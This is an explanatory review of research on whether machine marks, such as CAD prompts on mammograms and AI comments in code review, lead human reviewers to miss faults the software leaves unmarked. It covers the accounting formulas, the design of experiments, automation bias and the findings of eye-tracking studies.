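# Do machine marks make reviewers miss unmarked errors? Evidence from mammography and code review

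## What a machine mark does and how its cost is measured

A machine mark is a sign that software places on an image, a text or program code to point out a spot that deserves attention. The underline beneath a misspelt word is the most familiar kind. Radiologists have had marks on breast X-rays since 1998, and programmers now receive them as comments that an AI system attaches to lines of code. A mark is useful when it falls on a real fault that the person would have overlooked. But marks may also lead people to miss unmarked faults they would have caught alone, because they search the rest of the material less carefully or assume that an unmarked area is sound. This report calls that loss narrowing, and it is harder to measure than it looks.

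### Two search tasks

In breast screening, a specialist reader, usually a radiologist, examines a set of X-ray images of a woman's breasts, called a mammogram, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Cancers are rare, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts them at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. They are also easy to miss. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008) cites estimates that when a cancer is found between two screening rounds, radiologists who re-examine the earlier films find signs of an abnormality in 16% to 27% of cases.

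Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks possible abnormalities on such images. The reader has to notice a feature and then judge whether it looks like cancer. The designers meant CAD to help only with the noticing, according to *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of these tools.

In code review, too, a person searches a lot of sound material for a few faults and must judge whatever turns up. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it. The reviewer sees the changes file by file in hunks, each a contiguous block of changed lines, and looks for bugs among other things. But a biopsy settles whether a marked spot on a mammogram was cancer, whereas a bug in merged code may stay unknown for years, so experimenters often plant bugs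 (seeded defects) and record who finds them. One pull request can easily hold several bugs. A bug may also lie in the relation between two hunks, or in a line that should have changed and did not, where there is no obvious spot to mark.

### Marks during the search or after it

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, distinguish two ways of using CAD. In second-reader use, the reader searches the unmarked images first, then sees the marks and reconsiders. In concurrent use, the marks are visible from the start, which is quicker but gives them more chance to influence the reader.

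In principle, second-reader use can do no harm, because marks can only add to what readers find if they first search the images fully and then never drop a planned recall merely because the software marked nothing. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers keep to this procedure, since nothing in a clinic or trial necessarily stops them from slipping, perhaps unconsciously, into concurrent use.

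In screening, "second reader" often means a second person rather than a machine. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018) covers 99,013 mammograms. A first radiologist's readings led to the detection of 616 cancers, and a second radiologist's led to 82 more. The readings were blinded, meaning that neither radiologist saw the other's verdict, so one person's marks could not narrow the other's search.

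The machine can err by putting a false mark on a healthy spot or by leaving a real fault without a mark. A mammogram with several marks still has a missing mark if none of them is on the cancer. Designers can usually reduce missing marks by accepting more false ones, and CAD designers did so. Alberdi and colleagues cite a sensitivity of up to 90% for the market-leading tool of around 2000 and, in one study, an average of about two false marks per case.

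Such figures depend heavily on which cancers are tested. In 2003 *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported a test on mammograms that readers had originally passed as negative, 31 of them from women whose cancer appeared before the next screening round. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers classed as plain misses, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs. It also marked 73 of 89 mammograms from women without cancer. These numbers describe the software of that time, but the pattern of marking cancers with faint signs less often makes narrowing harder to measure.

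### The accounting

Let c be machine coverage, the share of real faults that the machine marks. Of those faults, people find a share a₀ without the aid and a₁ with it. Of the faults that the machine leaves unmarked, they find b₀ without the aid and b₁ with it. Sensitivity, the share of all real faults that people find, is then c·a₀ + (1 − c)·b₀ unaided and c·a₁ + (1 − c)·b₁ aided. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the aid:

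change in sensitivity = c(a₁ − a₀) + (1 − c)(b₁ − b₀)

The formula is based on a model by Strigini and colleagues. In their model, the reader's chance of missing a cancer is a weighted average of the chance when the machine succeeds and the chance when it fails. The first term of the change is the benefit on marked faults. The second term is negative if marks cause narrowing.

As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose marks raise the detection rate for marked faults from 0.70 to 0.85 but lower it for unmarked faults from 0.50 to 0.30.

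| Machine coverage c | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity aided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.660 | 0.740 | +0.080 |
| 0.57 | 0.614 | 0.614 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.575 | −0.025 |

The same reviewers, with the same reaction to marks, find more faults overall if the machine's coverage is high and fewer if it is low. The break-even coverage is the loss on unmarked faults divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on marked faults, here 0.20 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 0.57.

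Even in the favourable row, where coverage is 0.8, people find 4 fewer of the 20 unmarked faults, though they find 12 more of the 80 marked ones. A study that counts only the total will report a gain of 8. A study that reports no change may have averaged a benefit with a harm, which is what Alberdi and colleagues found when they reanalysed a British reader study. The benefit and the harm may also fall on different people. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) points out that an aid may lower the risk for the average patient and raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

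Average coverage can also be misleading. Strigini and colleagues worked through an example, with made-up but realistic values, in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. Readers using the aid miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the machine's failures on easy cancers tenfold lowers that only to 18.7%, because readers find most easy cancers with or without a mark. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

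The break-even figure holds only while reviewers' reactions stay fixed. If reviewers become less careful as the machine improves, b₁ falls while c rises, and part of the expected gain disappears. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which lead to needless tests for healthy women and waste developers' time.

Many studies report an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding a fault in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the probability of finding the fault divided by the probability of missing it. In the invented example, the fall in detection from 0.50 to 0.30 lowers the odds from 1 to 0.43, so the odds ratio is 0.43, while the ratio of the probabilities is 0.60. A reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities will think the harm is worse than it is. Readers also need the starting detection rate to use an odds ratio in the formula, because an odds ratio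 of 0.5 lowers a rate of 0.90 to 0.82 but lowers a rate of 0.50 to 0.33.

### The same faults, with and without marks

Suppose that reviewers working with marks find 72% of the marked faults and 35% of the unmarked ones. Reviewers who ignored the marks altogether could equally have produced these figures, so the gap does not show that the marks drew attention away from the unmarked faults.

For example, suppose that under any conditions people find 90% of 100 easy faults and 30% of 100 difficult ones, and that the machine marks 95 of the easy faults and 40 of the difficult ones. Most of the marked faults are then easy and almost all of the unmarked ones are difficult, so people detect 72% of the marked faults and 35% of the unmarked ones, even with no narrowing. If the machine's and people's failures were independent, both would miss 13% of all faults (0.325 × 0.40). Here both miss 21%, because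 they have trouble with the same faults. Strigini and colleagues call the difference a covariance, and it measures how far the machine and people tend to miss the same faults. The 2003 test of CAD on faint cancers is a reason to expect such overlap in practice.

A low detection rate on unmarked faults does not by itself show that marks make reviewers miss them. It has to be compared with b₀, the rate at which people find the same faults when they work without marks. Experimenters can have the same readers review the same cases with and without marks, in random order and with a long enough gap between readings, or they can give the cases to two comparable groups, only one of which sees the marks.

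Seeded defects allow a finer design with three groups of reviewers. The first sees no marks, the second sees marks that include one on the planted bug, and the third sees marks elsewhere but none on the bug. The difference between the second and third groups, a₁ − b₁, is the effect of marking that bug once marks are in use. It is not the benefit of the aid, because, as Strigini and colleagues warn, we cannot assume that people perform the same when the machine has failed them as they would with no machine. Nor can the whole difference be blamed on the missing mark. To detect narrowing, we have to compare the first and third groups.

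Even when two conditions use the same faults, other differences between them can change the miss rate. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether readers miss cancers because cancers are rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular caseload of a hospital practice, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers near 1%. The practice's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the women had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

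Difficulty cannot explain that gap, since the cancers were identical. But in the second session the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that motivation, if it differed, should have been higher in the clinic. Similarly, worse performance with marks can be attributed to the marks only if reviewers with and without them have the same time pressure, instructions and share of faulty cases.

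### Three ways to miss a fault

The accounting shows that someone missed a fault, but not how. A reviewer can miss one in three ways: never looking at the place (a search error), looking at it without recognising anything wrong (a recognition error), or recognising something suspicious and deciding not to report it (a decision error). This division goes back to Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, who in 1978 recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports that about 30% of the errors in that study were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

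These shares are inferred from gaze. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (2019), researchers counted a nodule as looked at if the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it. They then classed a miss as a failure to recognise the nodule if the gaze stayed there for under 600 milliseconds, and as a wrong decision if it stayed longer. Both limits are somewhat arbitrary. Wu and Wolfe stress that the area a person can take in at one glance varies with the image, the target and the surrounding clutter.

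Asking people where they looked is not a reliable way to find out. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to click on the 12 spots where their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Developers' accounts of which hunks they examined deserve the same caution.

Experts learn which parts of an image they can skip. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue in a scan but covered 75% of the nodules. Searching unmarked areas less is therefore a warning sign, but it does harm only if the person misses faults there as a result.

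Marks can act at more than one of these stages. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe three ways an aid might increase misses. People may cut their search short. They may dismiss a spot they have already noticed because it has no mark. Or they may demand stronger signs than before when no mark is present.

The last route is the least obvious, and it is a particular risk in second-reader use. A reader working alone would recall a woman with an ambiguous finding to be safe. If the same reader knows that marks are about to appear, they may provisionally record "no recall" and wait. If the finding is cancer and the machine marks nothing, the cancer goes unreported, even though the reader never reversed a decision or broke a rule. Clinics can follow up only a limited number of women, so if marks lead to extra recalls, readers have reason to be stricter about the rest. A stricter threshold also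 reduces false alarms, but a study that counts only the cancers readers found won't measure that reduction.

The remedy depends on how the marks cause reviewers to miss errors. Hiding the marks until a reviewer has finished a first pass keeps them from interfering with the search, but does little to help a reviewer who has become stricter about what counts as an error because they expect marks later. Eye-tracking can help distinguish the two causes, at least when the reviewer never looked near the error.

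### Automation bias, satisfaction of search and rare faults

Three older findings could explain why reviewers miss an unmarked fault, and only the first involves machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take a lack of output as a sign that nothing is wrong. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues introduced the term in a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight. Skitka and colleagues then moved the task to a laboratory and told student participants that the automated aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. Many still followed the aid when it contradicted the instruments. Acting on a false alert is called an error of commission. Narrowing appears as errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alert came.

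Psychologists have often put such errors down to complacency. Alberdi and colleagues make a good argument that this is too simple. The absence of a mark is evidence that the code is sound. Suppose that one hunk in 100 contains a bug, and that the machine marks 80% of the faulty hunks and 10% of the sound ones (again, invented figures). Only about one in 450 unmarked hunks then contains a bug, so a reviewer short of time is right to spend less of it on them, but will still miss some bugs that he or she would have found without the machine. False marks can do harm even when the reviewer doesn't trust the machine, because checking them takes time and attention.

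Satisfaction of search is the tendency to miss a second fault after finding a first. Radiologists described it in the 1960s, and *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research since then. The original explanation was that readers stop looking once they are content with one finding. But when researchers tested this some 30 years later, radiologists spent as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one, and later eye-tracking also showed that people kept searching after the first find. Adamo and colleagues therefore consider two other explanations, that a first find primes people to look for more of the same and that it takes up attention and memory. Each has some support, as does early stopping in some people, but none explains all the results. A reviewer who has found a marked bug may therefore miss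 an unmarked one in the same pull request, just as they might after finding a bug unaided.

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in misses when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The result of Evans and colleagues suggests that the effect extends to expert radiologists at work. Researchers disagree about the cause. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse it as a shift in the threshold for calling something a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute it to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

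A good machine makes faults rarer in the material it leaves unmarked, as in the example where the rate fell from one faulty hunk in 100 to one in 450. People might search that material less well simply because faults are rarer there, though this is conjecture. Faults are also far rarer in a screening clinic than in experiments, because researchers include extra cancer cases to keep trials short. People who expect a fault in every second case search differently from people who expect one in 200, so laboratory values of b₀ and b₁ may both be too high for the clinic, and the gap between them may differ there as well.

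## Mammogram readers when the machine is wrong

One of the largest controlled tests of CAD found no measurable effect on its users. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, asked 50 readers to judge the mammograms of 180 women twice, once with marks and once without, in random order. Thirty of the readers were radiologists, 15 were radiographers and five were breast clinicians, all from British screening centres. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had detected 40 of these cancers, while readers at screening had overlooked the other 20, which were found between screening rounds. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers did not recall, also hardly changed.

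The same team then designed a test to favour CAD. It used 44 cancers, each of which a reader had previously missed, and the team preferred those that the software marked. Among the 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% without marks to 81% with them, a gain just short of statistical significance.

### What the average concealed

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) draws on the raw data from the first experiment and argues that readers did not simply ignore the marks. They had some reason to ignore them, since the software put false marks on about 99 of the 120 healthy women's mammograms.

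They sorted the readers' decisions by what the software had done. It had correctly marked 45 of the 60 cancers, and readers missed 14.0% of these without CAD and 12.4% with it. Of the 15 cancers that had no correct mark, they missed 57.1% without CAD and 59.4% with it. Coverage was therefore 0.75, and the accounting formula gives

change in sensitivity = 0.75 × 0.016 + 0.25 × (−0.023) ≈ +0.006

With marks, readers detected slightly more of the marked cancers and slightly fewer of the unmarked ones. The gain slightly outweighed the loss, and neither was statistically significant. The same readers judged the same cancers with and without marks, so the comparison gives a fair estimate of narrowing, about two percentage points. Nearly all of the gap in detection between marked and unmarked cancers was also present when readers worked without marks.

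Alberdi and colleagues found stronger signs of influence in the decisions that changed. In 422 of 2,988 pairs of readings, a reader recalled a woman with cancer either only with CAD or only without it. When the software had marked the cancer, readers recalled the woman only with CAD in 147 pairs and only without it in 113. When it had not, they recalled her only with CAD in 73 pairs and only without it in 89. The odds that a changed decision was worse with CAD were 1.58 times as high for unmarked cancers as for marked ones (p = 0.027).

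The test behind that result treats the 422 changes as independent, though they come from only 50 people and 60 cancers. It also compares marked cancers with unmarked ones, so a benefit on the marked cancers could produce the result without any narrowing. Only the split of 89 to 73 bears on narrowing, and it could easily be due to chance.

Readers reacted most clearly to healthy women's mammograms that CAD left unmarked, making false recalls in 15.5% of readings without CAD and 9.7% with it. They evidently took the absence of marks as reassurance, and for these women they were right to. Readers had been told to use the marks only to direct their attention, but members of the team who watched them at work saw some also cite a missing mark as evidence against recall. One reader said of a marked area that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

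### Twenty cancers without a correct mark

Fifteen unmarked cancers are too few for a firm estimate of what happens when the machine fails. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a new set of 60 mammograms from the manufacturer's archive, half of them from women with cancer. The software had correctly marked only 10 of the 30 cancers. On 11 it had marked the wrong part of the mammogram, and on nine it had marked nothing. To make the session feel like a continuation of the trial, the team kept the number of cases the same and the rate of false marks within the earlier range.

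Twenty readers from the trial judged the set with CAD. On average, they recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial.

The team had not planned a comparison group because they only wanted to estimate how often readers err when CAD does. But the readers using CAD recalled so few of the women with cancer that the team recruited 19 other readers with similar years of experience to judge the same mammograms without it. This second group recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

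| Cancers | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| On mammograms with no mark | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 |

Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Both rows cover unmarked faults, but the loss was about twice as large when the mammogram had no marks at all. A mammogram with no marks may look like one the software has cleared, whereas a false mark at least gives the reader a reason to think about the film.

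Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the team classed six of the cancers as probably invisible based on the readers' comments. Excluding those six cancers, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For cancers marked in the wrong place, it was 55% with CAD and 67% without, and for cancers on films with no mark, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without. All these differences remained significant.

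Four of the six excluded cancers were on mammograms with no mark. The published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled these four women in roughly 36% of readings, against about 6% for readers with CAD. If the cancers really were invisible, the readers without CAD must have been reacting to something else on the films. The readers with CAD may have seen the same thing and decided against recall because the software had not marked it.

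### How much of the loss came from CAD?

The study did not randomly assign readers to work with or without CAD. The team recruited the group without CAD only after seeing the results of the group with it. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. All of the readers with CAD had taken part in the trial, but only 11 of the others had. The paper forms also differed, with a printed copy of the mammogram for readers with CAD and only a diagram of the breasts for the others.

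The first row of the table shows that readers with CAD did nine points worse than those without it even on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. They also recalled fewer healthy women, with a specificity of 90% against 86%. Neither difference was significant, but together they suggest that the group with CAD was more reluctant to recall anyone.

If we subtract nine points from every row as a rough allowance for the difference between the groups, the loss shrinks to four points for cancers marked in the wrong place and 16 points for those on films with no mark. The difference between the groups matters more when we use odds ratios, which are 0.47 for correctly marked cancers, 0.58 for those marked in the wrong place and 0.31 for those on unmarked films. Excluding the six cancers that were probably invisible raises the last figure to 0.42, hardly different from the 0.47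 for correctly marked cancers.

The readers with CAD clearly found fewer cancers, but it is much less clear that the missing marks were the reason. CAD might have made them stricter about every recall, which would still be a harm caused by the marks, or they might have been stricter to begin with. Only random assignment could distinguish these two explanations.

Readers' expectations also matter. In the trial, each set of 60 mammograms had included only one or two cancers among the 7 to 13 films without marks. In the new set, nine of the 27 films without marks showed cancer. The team wanted the readers to behave as before, so it did not tell them that the software would perform much worse. Of the 10 readers who later returned a questionnaire, four believed that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer seemed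 distracting.

The loss in 2004 is therefore best read as an estimate of what happens when a machine's coverage drops without its users knowing. That can happen outside a laboratory, for instance when a code-checking tool is run on a programming language it was not designed for. The loss is not an estimate of the everyday harm from a tool whose failures people have learned to expect.

The missing marks could have led readers to stop searching early or to dismiss a cancer they had already noticed. In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues said they had evidence only that readers dismissed cancers they had noticed, but recall decisions could hardly have shown whether readers stopped searching early.

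### Recalls that rest on the wrong spot

A mark refers to one place on the image, but a recall decision applies to the woman. A reader who overlooks a cancer may still recall her after mistaking a harmless shadow elsewhere for cancer, and a trial that counts recalls will record this as a success. Doctors may not then find the cancer, because the reader has pointed them to the wrong place.

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) re-examined the trial's original paper forms to see how often this had happened. Readers had drawn each suspicious feature on a sketch of the mammogram and graded it from 1 to 5. The team traced the software's marks and an expert's outline of the cancer onto a transparent sheet, laid it over each form and noted which features the reader had picked out. They did this for 2,889 forms covering 59 of the 60 cancers, because the forms for the other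 one were missing. Their main analysis left out 14 cancers that every reader had recalled both times.

For the remaining 45 cancers, about 13.5% of the recalls rested on something other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without it, though only 78 of these combinations of reader and cancer were the same in both conditions. On balance, therefore, false marks did not produce more of these lucky recalls. The team warned that a different rule for deciding whether a reader had identified the cancer could have given a higher or lower percentage.

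Similarly, a code reviewer may reject a faulty pull request because of a harmless line and never notice the bug. An experiment that records only approval or rejection would count this as a detected bug, so reviewers need to say where the fault is.

The forms also made it possible to measure narrowing spot by spot. The expert identified 82 cancer features in the 45 mammograms, and the software correctly marked 48 of them. With CAD, readers noted these 48 features 1.6 points more often than without it, and the other 34 features 4.7 points less often. For features that readers rated at least 3 out of 5 for suspicion, the gain was 2.0 points and the loss 3.7. All four changes were statistically significant in one-sided tests. Across all 82 features, noting fell by about one point on average and ratings of at least 3 fell by less than half a point, but neither average was distinguishable from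 zero.

This is better evidence of narrowing than the 2004 comparison because the same people judged the same features with and without marks. It also suggests a much smaller effect. A reader who overlooked an unmarked feature did not necessarily miss a cancer, since some mammograms showed more than one feature and the reader might still have noticed another.

Readers reacted most strongly to the false marks. They noted a harmless spot 12.3 points more often when CAD marked it, and rated it suspicious 4.9 points more often. These results make it unlikely that readers ignored CAD.

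### Skilled readers and difficult cancers

The loss may also be greater for some readers than for others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the 50-reader trial again to test whether CAD affected strong and weak readers differently.

They needed a measure of difficulty and a measure of skill, and took both from the readings without CAD. The difficulty of a cancer, d, is the share of the 50 readers who missed it. The skill of a reader, s, is

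s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader scores 1 for recalling every woman with cancer and nobody else, and 0 for recalling women at random. Recalling more women at random doesn't change the score, because specificity falls by as much as sensitivity rises. Readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

The team then fitted two logistic regressions, which are equations for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. One estimated the chance that a reader of skill s recalls a cancer of difficulty d without CAD, and the other estimated the same chance with CAD. The difference between them is the estimated impact of CAD:

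impact(d, s) = p_with(d, s) − p_without(d, s)

Since the form of these equations wasn't known in advance, the team tried powers and products of difficulty and skill one at a time, keeping a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for added complexity. This produced a map of estimated gains and losses, on which a skill of 0.65 appeared to separate the readers CAD had helped from those it had hindered. The team divided the readers at that value and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then returned to the raw decisions.

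Among the 44 less discriminating readers, the recall rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher with computer-aided detection (CAD) than without it (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most discriminating readers, the recall rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower with CAD (3.4 to 25.7).

In percentage points, the loss is nine times as large as the gain, but it applies to far fewer decisions. The 44 readers made 1,977 decisions about the easier cancers, so a gain of 1.6 points is about 32 extra recalls. The six readers made 89 decisions about the difficult ones, so a loss of 14.5 points is about 13 recalls, which leaves a net gain of about 19. In the whole trial, readers made 741 errors on cancers without CAD and 724 with it, a difference of 17 in nearly 3,000 decisions. An average effect that close to zero can therefore include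 a benefit for most readers and a serious loss for a few.

Whether it really did is less certain. Povyakalo and colleagues rightly call their analysis exploratory. They chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay, so the confidence intervals are less reassuring than they look. The original trial team had looked for different effects on able and less able readers and found no evidence of any.

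Another worry is regression to the mean. People who come top in one test have usually had some luck, and tend to do less well in the next. The six best readers were those who did best in the session without CAD, which was also the baseline for measuring their loss. They recalled 40% of the difficult cancers in that session, against 29% for everyone else, but only about 26% with CAD. Some of that fall could have occurred even if they had read the films again without CAD.

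Povyakalo and colleagues reply that skill scores and unaided sensitivity were not significantly correlated, so choosing readers by skill should not have selected those who had been lucky in spotting cancers. The reply has some force, but a p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that there was no correlation. In their 2008 paper, Alberdi and colleagues guarded against such selection better by calculating skill from both sessions together. They still found that CAD seemed to hinder the most effective 10% to 20% of readers on features of medium difficulty.

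But the software had marked those features correctly, so if the best readers did worse on them, missing marks cannot have been the cause. The team suggested that the marks distracted these readers, or that they had seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful spot made them less suspicious of it. The 2013 analysis is also inconclusive, because it found no significant effect on the best readers when the correctly marked cancers and the others were analyzed separately. CAD may well have hindered some skilled readers, but the evidence does not show that they overlooked cancers because the software had failed to mark them.

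### When the machine suggests a verdict

Later experiments often gave readers an assessment of the whole case. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories ranging from normal to strongly suspected cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

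| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still in fewer than half the cases. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would lead to more needless tests.

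These figures compare readings with correct AI suggestions to readings with wrong ones, not readings with AI to readings without it, so they do not measure narrowing. The 60-point gap in the first row combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The radiologists had also just seen the system get 10 out of 10 cases right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study measured reactions to advice that readers believed came from a newly developed AI product, rather than to a tool in clinical use.

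A wrong category differs from a missing mark because it explicitly answers the question the reader has to decide, so the reader can adopt it even after a thorough search of the image. A missing mark misleads only if the reader infers that an area is sound or doesn't look there. Grading on a scale also creates more ways to be wrong, because a neighbouring category counts as an error even where it would lead to the same treatment. In code review, the nearest equivalent to the Dratsch experiment is an AI verdict that a whole pull request is safe to merge. Comments on particular lines are closer to CAD.

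A smaller experiment in Milan showed a similar tendency. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a visual explanation of its output. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong and gave no explanation, they recorded automation bias in 36.1% of cases. The least experienced radiologists were again the most susceptible.

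However, people do not always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In programmes where two people read each mammogram, AI can replace the first reader. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with AI as first reader as with a person. Second readers seem to have been more willing to overrule the software. They also dismissed a few cancers that it had correctly flagged, and overall accuracy was lower with AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%). The study compared two sources of advice, so it does not show how the second readers would have done without a first opinion.

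### A return to the missing mark in 2026

The closest successor to the 2004 study is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with marks from a commercial system made by Lunit. The researchers deliberately included many cases the system had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and given false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

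On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader went from finding 10 of them to finding five or six. This loss is far larger than the two percentage points in the British trial of CAD, and differences between groups of people cannot explain it, because each reader was compared with their own performance without AI. With AI, the readers' eyes also paused slightly less often on these cases.

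But every reader worked without AI first, so by the second reading they had not only the AI's marks but also earlier experience with the films and the test. The results for healthy women suggest that this familiarity affected their decisions. On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer women even where the AI had marked something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images carried three false marks. Six of the 10 readers wanted to recall her in the first round, and two did in the second.

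Perhaps the AI allowed readers to dismiss their own doubtful findings elsewhere on those films. Or perhaps they had become stricter about recalls in general, and would have found fewer of the 14 missed cancers whatever the software did. A group that read the films twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. The 32-point fall is too large to dismiss, but it is safer to treat it as an upper estimate of the missing marks' effect in this test.

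Other limits affect how widely the result applies. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the researchers used one company's software and that the readers had little experience with AI. The test also contained far more machine errors than a clinic would see. If a system marks 90% of cancers in routine use, a loss of 32 points on the other 10% lowers total sensitivity by only 3.2 points. A gain of 3.6 points on the marked cancers would offset that loss.

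These readers had long experience, but studies differ on whether skill protects against the machine's errors. The Dratsch and Milan experiments found that inexperienced radiologists were the most vulnerable, while the 2013 reanalysis found the largest loss among the most discriminating readers. This may be partly because the machine made different kinds of errors. Resisting a wrong category takes confidence in one's own judgement, which usually grows with experience. A missing mark can only cause a reader to miss a cancer they would have found unaided, so the loss can be larger among skilled readers.

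The same reasoning suggests that less skilled readers have more to gain when the machine is right. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites another study from July 2026, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. But job titles and years of service are poor measures of ability. In the British trial, Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between radiologists and radiographers, although individual skill scores differed by a factor of two.

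## Where readers look when an image carries marks

Recall decisions show that a reader missed a cancer, but not whether the reader ever looked at it. If marks draw people away from the rest of an image, their eye movements should show it. Several teams have recorded eye movements, and all found that marks change how people look at an image. They differ on whether people then search less of it, and among trained readers a narrower search has not clearly reduced detections.

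### What a gaze recording can show

An eye tracker is a camera that estimates, many times a second, which point on a screen a person is looking at. The eyes rest briefly on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another, about four times a second. Researchers distinguish fixations from jumps by how fast the eyes move. They can then work out how soon a reader first looked at a fault, how long they looked at it and how much of the image they covered.

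People see some of the area around the point they fixate, so researchers typically draw a circle around each fixation and count everything inside it as searched. Coverage therefore depends on the size of the circle, and nobody knows exactly how large it should be. Wu and Wolfe describe one study of faint lung nodules that put the most useful radius at 3.5 degrees of visual angle. In another, observers saw a chest X-ray for only 300 milliseconds, and detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of fixation. A circle with a radius of 3.5 degrees has almost twice the area of one with a radius of 2.5 degrees, so two teams could report very different coverage for the same eye movements.

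Wu and Wolfe therefore advise caution about claims that a reader searched a certain share of an image. They are more confident in comparisons, such as a finding that people looked at more of an image in one condition than in another, as long as the area people take in at a glance stays the same. Marks could conceivably change that area if a bright box holds so much attention that people notice less around it.

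A fixation doesn't prove that the reader recognised anything, and it is even weaker evidence in code review. A reviewer can read every word of a faulty line and find nothing wrong, because the bug lies in how that line fits with another file.

*The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, a review of eye-tracking research, found a strong association between coverage and correct detections. But experienced radiologists look at less of an image, so wider coverage is not always better. If readers cover less of an image when it carries marks, they may have become careless or they may be choosing better where to look. To tell these explanations apart, researchers also have to count how many unmarked faults readers find.

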